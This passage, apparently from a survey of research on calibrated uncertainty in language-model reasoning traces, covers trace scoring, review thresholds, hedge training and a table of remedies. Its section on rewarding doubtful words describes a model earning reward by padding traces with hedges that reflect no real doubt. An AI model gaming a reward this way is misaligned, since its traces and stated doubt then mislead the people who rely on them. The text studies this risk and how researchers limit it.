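A program can also score the finished trace without retraining the model. SELFDOUBT does this by weighing hedges against checks. Another method is to train a second model to read the trace and estimate the chance that the answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained one for comparison, and its calibration error was 7 points on HotpotQA but 24 on the other datasets, where its AUROC was only 0.58.

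The program could pass on answers with a high score, add a caveat to those in the middle and send the lowest to a person for review. The thresholds determine how many wrong answers it catches and how many right ones it flags unnecessarily. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and the program flags 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones, which is plausible for a score with an AUROC of about 0.8. It then flags 120 wrong answers and 120 right ones, so half of the flags are unnecessary. The error rate among unflagged answers is about 11%, compared with 20% among all answers.

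With a threshold, a small change in a score can also reverse a decision. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models for their confidence in 100 fixed answers, using different but equivalent prompts. With a threshold of 0.8, changing the prompt reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions. Taking more samples doesn't always help. All the samples agreed on four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight.

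A score can support a general warning, such as "this answer may be wrong", but it can't identify the doubtful fact. To write "assuming 2028 is a leap year", a program would have to find the doubt in the trace, check whether the model settled it later, and state any remaining doubt in the answer. A second language model could attempt this, but judge models already give conflicting results on simpler labels such as self-correction. None of the studies described here tests whether a program can do it reliably.

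Copying every hesitation into the answer would mislead readers, though it would be easier than reporting only the remaining doubt. In the earlier example of 300 doubtful traces, the model had settled its doubt in 200, so two thirds of the copied caveats would concern settled questions. Readers would have to ignore most of the caveats or reject many right answers.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed a measure that penalises both too much hedging and too little. The faithfulness score that Gani and colleagues use does the same.

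### Which remedies change the answer?

Training can teach a model to express doubt in the wording of its answers. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes models that learn from answers with added uncertainty phrases, chosen to match how likely such answers are to be right. The models always answer, hedging where appropriate. Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out that, with this kind of training, a model's expressed confidence can only be as good as the estimates used to build the examples.

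| Remedy | What the user reads | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention during the trace (Liu and colleagues) | "I don't know" and a reason, instead of an answer | Up to 2.5 points of accuracy on answerable problems |
| Calibration reward (Damani and colleagues) | The same answer, with an analysis and a number if the product shows them | Calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions |
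| Marker in the trace (Guo, Gu and colleagues) | An answer, possibly revised after a search | Flags on about a quarter of right answers |
| Training on hedged examples | An answer with a hedge in its wording | Depends on the estimates behind the examples |
| Score from the finished trace | The same answer, possibly with a general caveat or after review | Needless caveats and reviews |

The hedged examples come closest to the caveats discussed here, but they express how likely the answer is to be right, not which fact is uncertain. The reason given with "I don't know" does identify the missing fact, but the user gets no answer, even when a conditional one would be useful.

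### The risk of rewarding the words

Doubtful language in the trace is easy to count, so developers could try to close this gap by rewarding it. A model could then earn the reward by adding hedges that reflect no real doubt, which would make the trace less informative. Guo, Gu and colleagues penalized the model for using the marker more than twice, which limits the most obvious form of this padding.

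The closest evidence comes from the mathematics experiments by Damani and colleagues. Their reward scored the stated confidence and required an analysis in the right format, but did not score the analysis's content. Calibration improved, but the analyses remained generic and often did not refer to particular steps in the solution. This shows that a model can learn to state better-calibrated confidence without learning to explain its doubt. It doesn't prove that rewarding specific doubtful phrases would degrade the trace, because the experiments did not include such a reward.

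To improve the analyses, the team first fine-tuned the model on 500 of the base model's solutions, to which DeepSeek-R1 had added analyses. On other subjects, calibration error fell from 25 points to 18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.
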